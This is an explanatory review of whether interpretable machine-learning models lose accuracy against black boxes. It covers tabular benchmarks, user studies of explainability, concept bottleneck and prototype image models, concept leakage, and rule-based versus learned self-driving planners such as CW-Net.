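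Johansson and colleagues got a result less favourable to interpretable models in 2011, on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. Black boxes were generally more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was often quite limited. The two results are compatible, because black boxes may often be more accurate in one field even if they seldom are across many, and a count of ties doesn't measure how large the other losses are. Predicting what a molecule will do may also depend on combinations of chemical properties that a short list of rules can't capture, whereas a borrower's missed payments are informative on their own.

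The 70% figure could be too low, because the article describes the interpretable models as small trees, short sets of rules and simple linear models, and newer additive models might have tied on more of the data sets. It could also be too high, because the usual benchmark data sets are often poor. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, very small sets, images turned into tables, and tables that leaked the answer. Almost any model will do well on a table that leaks the answer, so a tie on it is uninformative.

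### The gap in 2025 and 2026

TabArena is a benchmark that its maintainers intend to keep correcting and extending. Its first version compares 16 kinds of model, including EBM, XGBoost and two other boosted-tree systems, several neural networks, and three networks pretrained on many other tables. A pretrained network takes the rows of a new table as input and makes predictions without the usual training.

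The rules are about as fair as any in this field. Most models are tested with one default configuration and 200 random ones, and each configuration gets up to an hour on each training split. Where possible, the team agreed the range of settings with the model's designers, and EBM's designers supplied the range for EBM. Small data sets get ten rounds of three-way splitting because luck affects their scores more.

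Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees are still strong, but that the best neural networks equal or beat them once tuned and averaged over several configurations. This updates the common view, repeated in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Pretrained networks did best on small data sets. The most accurate systems combined several kinds of model, so the best system without an explainability requirement is now a mixture of black boxes, which is harder to understand than any of its parts.

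An interpretable model can benefit from averaging too. The average of several sums of curves is also a sum of curves, so a team could average 20 EBMs and still plot a single curve for each column, as long as it averages the scores before turning them into probabilities. An average of 20 decision trees, however, is as hard to read as a small random forest.

TabArena's leaderboard doesn't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because its Elo ratings depend on how often one model beats another, regardless of the margin. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. An interpretable model that lost to its rivals by a thousandth of a point on every data set would rank far below them. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, analyses TabArena's error measures instead of these combined ratings, with separate results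 for 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with more than two classes and 13 with a numerical answer.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) estimates the gap more directly, using 24 real data sets and 16 artificial ones. Krishnamoorthy's own interpretable method limits the number of components in a model in advance. Its mean AUC was within 1.4 points of that of tuned boosted trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. On average, the boosted trees would rank at most about 14 more pairs correctly out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The loss could still be larger on some of the 40 data sets.

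EBM had a small but statistically significant lead in AUC over this compact method, but it stores its curves as much larger lookup tables. The size of the tables overstates how hard EBM is to read, because people look at each curve as a plot instead of reading every entry. Anyone approving the model for use would still have many plots to check.

These results suggest that a model short enough to read in full may lose about a point of accuracy, and one that people can plot may lose somewhat less. Both estimates apply only roughly to ordinary tables, because Krishnamoorthy designed the artificial data sets to test how models handle combinations of columns.

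Interpretable models are most likely to fail on those combinations. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of two medical test results that are uninformative separately but predict disease together. In driving, the side an obstacle is on and the direction the car swerves may each do little to predict a collision, but together they matter a great deal. A method that first discards every column that looks useless on its own would discard both. Krishnamoorthy's method looks for such pairs before discarding anything, and it beat all its rivals on data sets where columns were strong predictors in pairs but weak ones alone. It did worse when the answer depended on three or more columns at once.

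The 1.4-point loss that Krishnamoorthy reports is relative to boosted trees, not a pretrained network or a mixture of models, so the loss relative to the best system now available may be larger.

### Does the gap grow with more data?

Standard learning theory suggests that the accuracy gap between flexible and simpler models should grow with sample size, because more data reduces the flexible model's estimation error. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* agrees in part, describing additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Results from Bell and colleagues also fit this pattern, with almost no gap on 1,044 student records but a clear lead for XGBoost on one measure on 21,613 house sales. However, these two problems differ in much more than size, and Chen and colleagues found no gap on about 10,000 loan records.

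Pretrained networks complicate the prediction because they do best on small tables, where theory seemed to favour the interpretable model. The theory applies to models that learn from the same examples, but a pretrained network has also learned from other tables. The accuracy loss could therefore be substantial on a few hundred rows, smaller on a few thousand, and larger again on millions. This pattern is a guess, and testing it would require scoring EBM and its best rival on samples of different sizes from the same table.

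The evidence also comes from data sets much smaller than those a driving company collects. TabArena's first version excludes data sets with more than 250,000 training rows. It also excludes data in which the rows depend on one another or conditions change over time, both of which are normal in driving records.

### Do people understand the interpretable models better?

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that a tree or a weighted sum is easier to understand than a black box. Bell and colleagues tested this assumption on two problems that public officials might face. In the first, a school can give extra tutoring to at most a quarter of its students, so it predicts which ones will fail. In the second, tax assessors in a Washington State county can inspect at most a quarter of the houses, so the county predicts which ones would sell for at least $645,000.

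They trained three kinds of black-box model and four interpretable models on each problem. The table gives the best percentage score in each group. Precision here is the share of positive predictions in the model's top-ranked quarter that are correct. Recall is the share of all failing students, or all expensive houses, that appear in that quarter.

| Problem | Measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
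|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89 | 88 |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77 | 77 |
| Students | Recall in the top quarter | 80 | 79 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89 | 88 |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85 | 78 |
| Houses | Recall in the top quarter | 77 | 74 |

The seven-point gap in precision on houses is the only large one, but the three-point gap in recall may matter more to the county. About a quarter of the houses, roughly 5,400, were above the price threshold, so the model with higher recall would find about 160 more of them. On AUC, the interpretable models were slightly ahead on both problems. Whether these data show a trade-off depends on which measure the official cares about. The student scores are somewhat inflated for every model because two columns included information from the year the models were predicting.

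To measure explainability, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was shown either alone or with SHAP diagrams of how much each column had contributed to the decision. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. Everyone also saw an overview of how important each column was to the model.

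For each model, participants predicted the output for a particular student or house and then, for another case, named the column that was most important in the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

Interpretable models gave no significant advantage on either task, in either group. People were best at predicting a model's output when the model was a black box, without SHAP in the student study and with it in the housing study. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing in both studies, and these differences were statistically significant. The paper concludes that there was neither a direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability nor an advantage in explainability for interpretable models.

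Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded some people. In the student study, 41 of the 77 people who saw the linear formula said they were confused, compared with 14 of the 69 who saw the black box alone. Many people who saw the tree assumed that the question at the top of the diagram, or one at the end of a branch, must be the most important, although the overview contradicted this. In the housing study, 75 of the 88 people who saw the black box with SHAP chose the assessor's grade of the house as the most important column. Those who saw the tree mostly chose living area (30), size above ground (24) or grade (20).

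These results are a good reason not to assume that a model is easy to understand because it belongs to a family considered interpretable. They are weaker evidence that black boxes are just as explainable, because a non-significant difference doesn't establish equality and the second task partly tested whether people could read the importance overview. The authors add that some participants misunderstood that task and named the column that mattered most for the individual case.

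The survey's black box was also a random forest rather than XGBoost, so participants never saw the model with the large lead. The forest's precision on houses was 78%, the same as the decision tree's. The claim that a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable would be more convincing if the same black box had ranked first on both measures.

Bell and colleagues' two tasks also leave out much of what a safety engineer needs. A person can learn to predict that a car will brake for red lights without discovering that it also brakes for an ambulance's flashing light. In the pneumonia study, the important question was whether someone who knew medicine could spot and correct a wrong term, which neither task measures.

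### Choosing columns that people understand

Some of the confusion may come from the columns themselves. A short rule about "GTP" is useless to a patient who doesn't know that GTP is a liver enzyme. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two public data sets. One records which customers left a phone company, and the other contains body measurements for predicting who smokes. Of 163 responses, 54 were complete and careful enough to use, which gave each column about 13 ratings.

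Their method selects the ten columns that best predict the outcome, then keeps the five that people found easiest to understand. They compared models trained on these five with models trained on the five most predictive columns. The table shows balanced accuracy (in per cent), which weights each outcome equally.

| Data set | Model | Five most predictive columns | Five easier columns |
|---|---|---|---|
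| Phone customers | Decision tree | 74.56 | 73.08 |
| Phone customers | Random forest | 75.05 | 75.26 |
| Smoking | Decision tree | 76.05 | 75.57 |
| Smoking | Random forest | 75.70 | 75.49 |

The largest loss is about one and a half points, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. The researchers used a single split into training and test data, so differences of a few tenths of a point may well be luck. Because both sets of models use only five columns, the comparison measures the loss from choosing easier columns, but not the additional loss from leaving out the rest.

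The gain in understanding was modest too, with the average difficulty of the chosen columns falling by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Some ratings seem to reflect unclear labels more than hard ideas. In the smoking data, people gave the worst score to "hearing (left)", probably because nobody had explained the measurement scale. Understandable columns can also produce awkward explanations. One of the new explanations counts a payment method that "is not Electronic check" against the prediction that a customer will stay, so the reader has to work out how the customer does pay. Rossberg and colleagues have yet to test the explanations on users.

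## Comparisons on images: models that must name what they see

A doctor can explain to a patient what a column such as "GTP" means, but the individual numbers in an image have no such meaning. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Anyone could follow the rule "if the red value in row 80, column 112 is above 140, predict a robin", but it would be useless, because that point would show sky if the bird had perched slightly further left. An interpretable image model therefore has to calculate quantities that people understand before making a prediction. Researchers have mainly tried two kinds of quantity, named concepts and resemblance to parts of stored pictures.

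### Deciding from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to make an ordinary image network base its predictions on named concepts. One of their networks grades knee arthritis from an x-ray. The first part of the network turns the image into ten concept scores, for features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part calculates a severity grade from those scores alone. In a car, one of the concepts might be "close to cyclist", and researchers have tested a concept layer in a real vehicle.

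To build such a model, engineers resize one layer of a network so that it has one output per concept. They then train it on images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer. In joint training, the two parts learn together by minimising a single quantity:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The task loss measures how wrong the final answers are, and the concept losses measure how far the scores are from the labels. With λ at zero, the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary black box. A larger λ keeps the scores closer to the labels. In independent training, the second part learns from the human labels instead of the network's scores, so the two parts never adapt to each other. In sequential training, which comes in between, the first part learns the concepts, and then the second part learns from the first part's finished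 scores.

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change the model's score for it, and the second part of the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the scores with the labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. However, in a joint model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the scores with the labels slightly increased the error.

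The team also trained models to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table shows the original results, where lower numbers are better.

| Model | Knee x-rays (error in grade) | Birds (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
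| Black box, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Black box, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the knee images, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what determines it. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary black box, which is expected from learning theory when a constraint suits the problem.

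On birds, the joint bottleneck was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary black box. The fairer comparison is with the network in the last row, which was trained with the same concept labels but didn't have to base its predictions on those concepts. The joint bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate than that network, and the independent bottleneck was 7.8 points less accurate.

These scores come from test images that resemble the training images. Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black box was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. They call this a toy experiment, and both error rates are very high, but having to use concepts made the network more accurate here.

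### Deciding by resemblance

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, built one for the same bird photographs. It classifies a picture in three steps:

1. The network converts the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each summarised by a list of numbers.
2. It compares every cell with stored prototypes, ten for each species, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
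3. It multiplies these similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to give each species a total. The species with the highest total is the answer.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.5 to a stored woodpecker head, and the wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a stored wing. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these numbers are part of the calculation.

Training first moves cells from each picture towards a prototype of the correct species and away from prototypes of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training picture of its species, so users can see what the network compares pictures with. Finally, it adjusts the weights. Chen and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, the replacement step can't change a confident correct answer if the prototypes move only a little.

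They added prototypes to six standard networks and tested them on cropped photographs. Accuracy rose for two networks, by up to 2.9 points, and fell for four, by up to 3.5. Adding the totals from three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, about the same as the best networks then available for cropped photographs, but a user would have to inspect 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three prototype networks reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best network in their comparison.

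A prototype explanation also doesn't specify whether the two patches it identifies as similar share a colour, a shape or a texture, because the network calculates similarity from numbers that nobody can interpret. The highlighted patch may even be the wrong one. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cells deep inside a network need not line up with the same places in the original image.

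### Who chooses the concepts?

Experts chose the concepts for the knee x-rays, so the terms are familiar to radiologists, but someone has to label the training images with them. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes such labels as expensive, slow to obtain and hard to collect at scale. The experts may also have left out a concept the task requires.

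Many recent methods ask a language model to list the concepts instead. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for photographs of skin lesions, this produced suggestions such as "warm to the touch", which a camera cannot record. The paper's own method extracts concepts from a network that already performs the task (MIT, *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, March 2026).

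A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Next, a language model that accepts images compares ten pictures that strongly activate a feature with ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept the feature represents. It also labels up to about 1,000 pictures as containing the concept or not. The researchers use these labels to train a concept layer, and a weighted sum of that layer's outputs produces the answer. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet, a collection of over a million general photographs.

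Using more concepts usually raises accuracy but makes explanations longer, so De Santis and colleagues compared methods with explanations of equal length. They required five concepts, on average, to account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score. The table gives accuracy in per cent under that limit. For skin lesions, it also gives balanced accuracy, because some types are much rarer than others.

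| Data set | Approximate training images | Black box | Best earlier method | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6,000 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Skin lesions | 10,000 | 79.4 | 64.6 | 72.8 |
| Skin lesions, balanced | 10,000 | 75.4 | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 76.2 | 62.2 | 72.2 |

Models using the extracted concepts lost 3.0 points of accuracy on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions, so the size of the data set doesn't predict the loss. The medical result is the most worrying, since 6.6 points means about 100 more mistakes on a test set of some 1,500 images. De Santis told MIT, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

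These figures are clearly better than those of the earlier methods in the table, but none of those methods used concepts that experts chose for the task, so the comparison doesn't show that extracted concepts are better than a radiologist's. The black boxes are also fairly old designs. The 86.5% in Chen and colleagues' comparison is nearly 13 points above the 73.7% here, although a better network could presumably supply better concepts too.

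*AnyBottle* (2026) reports no accuracy loss. On six image collections, its small sets of extracted concepts matched or exceeded the accuracy of the black box they were learned from. On three of them, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the method's full accuracy. One of these is Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. On skin lesions, the black box was weak and therefore easier to match. The result is encouraging for narrow tasks but less informative about tasks with hundreds of similar classes.

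Extraction also makes the names less certain. A feature's name is only a guess about what activates it. De Santis and colleagues found that their language model had named some skin-lesion features after skin tone, probably because it was misled by highlighting on the surrounding skin. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model to discard extracted concepts that describe the background or can't be seen.

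When concepts are named correctly, the names can help someone find an error. In one skin-lesion photograph, the MIT method wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. Setting that concept's score to zero changed the prediction to the correct diagnosis.

### How a concept score can hide other information

Matching a black box's accuracy is useful here only if the decision really depends on the concepts. The concept scores can also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage.

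Suppose a network has to distinguish two equally common species of gull using a single concept, "yellow legs". Both species have yellow legs, so the concept can't separate them. But the network can give the first species a score of 0.62 and the second a score of 0.58. Someone who counts any score above 0.5 as "present" will see the same explanation for both. The next layer can choose the first species whenever the score is above 0.60 and be right every time.

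The concept loss does little to prevent this. The usual loss for a concept that is present is minus the natural logarithm of its score. Giving every gull a score of 0.60 produces an average loss of 0.5108, and giving half of them 0.62 and the other half 0.58 produces 0.5114. Joint training can therefore solve the task perfectly while raising the concept loss by only 0.0006.

The explanation is no longer faithful, because the tiny difference in scores determined the species, not the yellow legs. Corrections can also do harm. If a person confirms that the legs are yellow and sets the score to 1, the next layer will choose the first species even when the bird belongs to the second. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that corrections may reduce accuracy in this way. This effect probably explains why using true values made Koh and colleagues' joint model worse when λ was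 small.

Experiments confirm that networks learn such codes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts gave no information about the answer. A model that passed on its exact scores still had high accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing.

De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an earlier method with random words, and the method still came close to the black box's accuracy on birds using only one or two words per decision. The earlier method had looked for each concept only in pictures of the species assigned to that concept, so learning a concept was nearly the same as learning the species. The MIT method avoids that mistake, and its real concepts beat random words when three to five contributed to a decision. With ten or more, random words did about as well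 as the real concepts.

Some designs increase leakage by giving the next layer more information. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Such models are often as accurate as black boxes, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they achieve this by favouring accuracy over interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that they may be less interpretable than the standard design.

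### How much of the bird accuracy comes from the concepts?

Bird photographs are the standard test for concept bottlenecks, and Saralajew and colleagues have examined where the bottlenecks' accuracy on them comes from. Koh and colleagues set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. These labels agree with what an annotator recorded for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks matched them about 97% of the time. To match them that often, a network must infer many concepts from the species, which is the reverse of how a bottleneck is supposed to work.

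Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the concept labels for individual photographs, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas reported accuracies for common concept models exceed 70%. A model whose concepts encode only what they name might still do better than 37.5%, because a single paid worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels omit shades of colour that a network could legitimately use.

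A second test changed how much of the picture could influence each concept score. With an ordinary network, a separate classifier could recover the species from the scores 72% of the time. When each score depended only on a small patch, its accuracy fell to 43%, close to what is possible from the labels alone. Even then, some scores named for the body, wing or tail depended on the bird's head. In a concept embedding model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had already reported that learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

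If 43% is roughly what these concepts support, a bird classifier that relied only on them would lose around 30 points of accuracy or more, instead of the two to eight that Koh and colleagues' figures suggest. Part of that loss comes from poor labels and an incomplete list of concepts, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy an interpretable model must give up. The knee result is more reliable. The labels describe individual x-rays, and the second part of the independent model learned from those labels, so it could not learn a hidden code, yet the model still matched the ordinary black box.

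### Measuring and removing leakage

The simplest measure of leakage is surplus accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. That best accuracy is usually unknown, and surplus accuracy doesn't show which concept is leaking.

Parisini and colleagues instead measure how much each score reveals about the answer beyond what the true concept reveals. In the gull example, knowing that the legs are yellow provides no information about the species, but knowing whether the score is 0.62 or 0.58 identifies it. The score therefore leaks one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They also measure how much the scores reveal about one another, since the score for "yellow legs" might carry information about the beak.

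On real images, researchers have to estimate these quantities with another classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their own measure was, and they tested it mainly on artificial data. A low leakage score can also lead an engineer to approve an unfaithful explanation. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the least faithful explanation of the four tested had almost no leakage, because it predicted the answer directly from the image without using its concepts.

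Rounding scores to yes or no removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.58, but it also removes genuine uncertainty about a half-hidden wing. The 2022 study recovered some of the lost accuracy by averaging several rounded predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) recognised. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the bird models have 112 answers.

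Other remedies measurably reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues' error rate on birds rose from 19.9% to 24.0% with independent training, and to 22.4% when the model passed on probabilities instead of raw scores, though corrections then worked better. With a limit of five concepts, the MIT method's accuracy on skin lesions was 2.8 points below its average over limits from five to 30. Some models have a disclosed bypass that lets the final layer use unnamed information from the image, and closing it can also reduce accuracy substantially.

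*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage isn't always harmful, but it treats a bypass as a direct route for leakage. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A declared bypass is still preferable to a hidden code, because a safety engineer can switch the bypass off and measure how much the decisions depended on it.

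In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the score for aggressiveness also includes the model's estimate of spread, a doctor who corrects the score will unknowingly change that estimate too. Hospitals could add spread as a separate concept, but they would need body scans as well as biopsies to train the model.

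## Driving planners built from rules or named concepts

A driving system turns what it detects directly into movement, unlike a treatment recommendation, which has no effect until a doctor acts on it. It usually does this in stages. The perception stage uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to list nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Many systems then predict where each object will go. The planner uses this information, a map and a route to choose a path for the next few seconds, and the control stage turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

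Separate stages help engineers find faults. If a car brakes on an empty road, an engineer can inspect the list of objects that perception sent to the planner. If the list includes a pedestrian who was never there, perception failed. If the list is correct, the fault is in a later stage.

Engineers train an end-to-end driving model as a whole to turn sensor input into a path. Such a model can use details that a list of objects would leave out, such as a cyclist glancing over her shoulder. However, *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that without clear boundaries between stages, engineers can no longer test each stage separately. They have to fix errors by changing the data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses about what went wrong.

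A system with separate stages can still contain a black box, because its planner may be a neural network.

### How tests score driving

An open-loop test gives the planner recorded scenes and measures how far its path is from the human driver's. The planner's choices don't affect the next scene, so if it steers 20 centimetres too far left, that scene still starts from where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the next moment starts from wherever the planner has taken the car, so small errors can build up until the car leaves its lane.

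Motional, a self-driving car company, used both kinds of test in a 2023 competition based on nuPlan, a collection of about 1,500 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Motional's *The 2023 nuPlan Planning Challenge* lists one open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes. In the non-reactive closed-loop mode, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does, while in the reactive mode they respond to it.

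NAVSIM, a later benchmark that uses recorded sensor data, scores each scene with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score:

score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and either ½ or 0 if it causes one. D is 1 if the car stays within the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. T is 1 if the car never gets too close in time to a collision. P is the car's progress, from 0 to 1, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

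A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does nothing wrong scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or about 0.92. A car that never moves still scores 0.58, while one that drives perfectly except for leaving the road scores 0. The formula therefore penalizes a dangerous error much more than a slow journey, unlike a simple count of wrong decisions.

A dangerous planner can still have a high average of these scores. Suppose one planner scores 0.94 in each of 100 scenes, and another scores 0.95 in 99 scenes and 0 in the last, where it hits someone. The second planner's average is higher by 0.0005. A difference of one point out of 100 might mean slightly slower driving everywhere or one more serious collision per 100 scenes.

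NAVSIM also simulates the chosen path for only a few seconds and doesn't let the planner revise it. Motzkus and Bernhard classify NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark.

### Rules against learning

PDM-Closed, a planner that Daniel Dauner and colleagues built from rules, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It proposes several paths along the lane at different speeds, simulates each one a few seconds ahead, and scores the results for things like collisions, progress and comfort. The car then follows the path with the highest score. An engineer can retrace these steps to find out why the car braked.

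According to Motional, planners in the challenge received a map and a description of the vehicles, bicycles and obstacles that perception had already detected. Rule-based planners therefore didn't need rules for detecting objects in images, the part of driving that suits them least. Rudin expects simple models to do well under roughly these conditions.

The scoring also suited PDM-Closed. NAVSIM's formula comes from PDM-Closed and closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the planner chose paths by nearly the same standard the organisers used to judge them. A planner that learns to copy human drivers scores well only to the extent that driving like the people in the recordings also satisfies the formula.

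The win still matters, because a car should avoid collisions and keep moving. It shows that an interpretable planner can beat the black boxes other teams built for the same task, so a trade-off isn't inevitable in planning. It is weaker evidence about real roads, where a planner must handle situations its designers didn't anticipate. If the perception system labels an ambulance with flashing lights only as a vehicle, this kind of planner has no rule for giving way to it.

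Research has since shifted towards end-to-end models and benchmarks that start from camera images. Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) report that CLEAR, a learned planner, scored 93.7 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, and they describe this as state of the art. CLEAR generates several candidate paths and chooses among them using a small language model trained on questions about driving. CLEAR uses the language model's internal activity instead of its words, so the choice doesn't come with a readable reason.

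CLEAR's score shows that learned planners can do very well on this benchmark when they start from images. It doesn't show that they beat rule-based planners when both receive the same list of objects, because a rule-based planner can't use an image until a perception network has turned it into such a list. The score also can't be compared directly with results on nuPlan, where a planner has to keep driving from wherever its earlier choices took the car.

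Some of the rule-based approach remains in the learned planners. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that models in one current group typically learn to estimate the NAVSIM score of each candidate path. One of these models, GTRS, has a separate output for each part of the score. An engineer can see that GTRS rejected a path because it predicted a collision rather than an uncomfortable ride, but can't see why it predicted the collision.

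### How the Concept-Wrapper Network works

Researchers at MIT and Motional took a planner already trained to drive and made its last step depend on named concepts. They published the result, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

The original planner, as the team described it in 2024, works in three steps:

1. It proposes 146 candidate paths. A fixed procedure generates 143 of them, and a network that predicts how traffic will move supplies the other three.
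2. Encoders, which are networks that summarise their input, turn the scene and each candidate path into a list of numbers.
3. A reward layer turns each list into a single score, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net keeps the first two steps unchanged. The team froze those networks during training and replaced only the reward layer. A concept classifier scores each candidate path on every concept, and a new reward layer ranks the paths using those scores. Tomov (2026), an engineer at Motional and one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final stage acts only on these concepts, which the dashboard also displays.

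One of the 2024 versions had eight concepts, five of which described the car's movement (left, right, straight, slow and stopped). The other three were whether the car was at an intersection, approaching a stopped vehicle, or within three metres of another vehicle. A second version had ten concepts, including nearby pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

The team trained the two new parts together by minimising a single quantity:

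total loss = ½ × (concept loss + path loss)

The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from the labels. The path loss measures how badly the new reward layer fails to pick the path the original planner picked. Neither loss uses the human driver's actions.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the training set as 130 million labelled examples. In 2024 the team counted each candidate path separately, so 500,000 recorded moments became about 70 million examples. If the newer figure was counted the same way, the training set contains far fewer than 130 million distinct driving situations.

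The team also built a simpler version in which the original planner drives the car and the concept classifier runs beside it. The classifier's explanations are post hoc, so they can't affect how the car drives, but they may not be faithful. The claim that CW-Net's explanations are faithful by design applies only to the version in which the concepts determine the path.

### Does CW-Net drive as well as a black box?

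Tomov reports that adding the concepts changed driving performance by less than 1%, and concludes that CW-Net provides explanations "without sacrificing performance". The 2024 results were similar, with an average difference between CW-Net and the original planner of less than 0.01 on the team's measures across nuPlan's validation scenes.

The comparison is fair in that both versions share the same encoders and candidate paths. But it can't measure the full accuracy loss, because the baseline was not the best black box available. Tomov describes the baseline as an earlier experimental version with competitive performance but "notable gaps". In the 2024 simulations, the original planner avoided collisions in over 90% of runs when the car was following a lane or slowing from high speed. When the car started from a standstill, the planner avoided collisions in only 81% of runs and covered 74%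 of the human driver's distance.

Training CW-Net to copy this planner also made a tie likely. If the original planner makes a bad choice in 10% of scenes, a perfect copy makes the same bad choices, and the comparison shows no loss. The comparison doesn't test whether a network restricted to these concepts could match a better planner, such as one that makes bad choices in only 5% of scenes. The result does show that a concept layer can reproduce this planner's choices closely, which is useful to a company that is already satisfied with its planner.

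The concept scores were often wrong. In 2024 the team tested them on held-out data from both versions. Average precision was 23%, so fewer than a quarter of the concepts the classifier reported were present. Average recall was 77%, so it reported about three-quarters of those that were present. If a concept with these average figures applied to 100 of 10,000 moments, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them and also report it in about 258 moments where it was absent.

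Performance varied widely between concepts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82 for "slow" and about zero for "cyclist". The published version may be more accurate, and MIT News says the large training set made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter article on the *Nature* paper, notes that the paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

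An explanation can be faithful to the planner and still be wrong about the road. If the classifier scores an empty road as containing a stopped vehicle and the reward layer brakes because of that score, the display correctly identifies the cause of the braking. The message will mislead a passenger who takes it as a description of the road, but it shows an engineer a fault in the planner.

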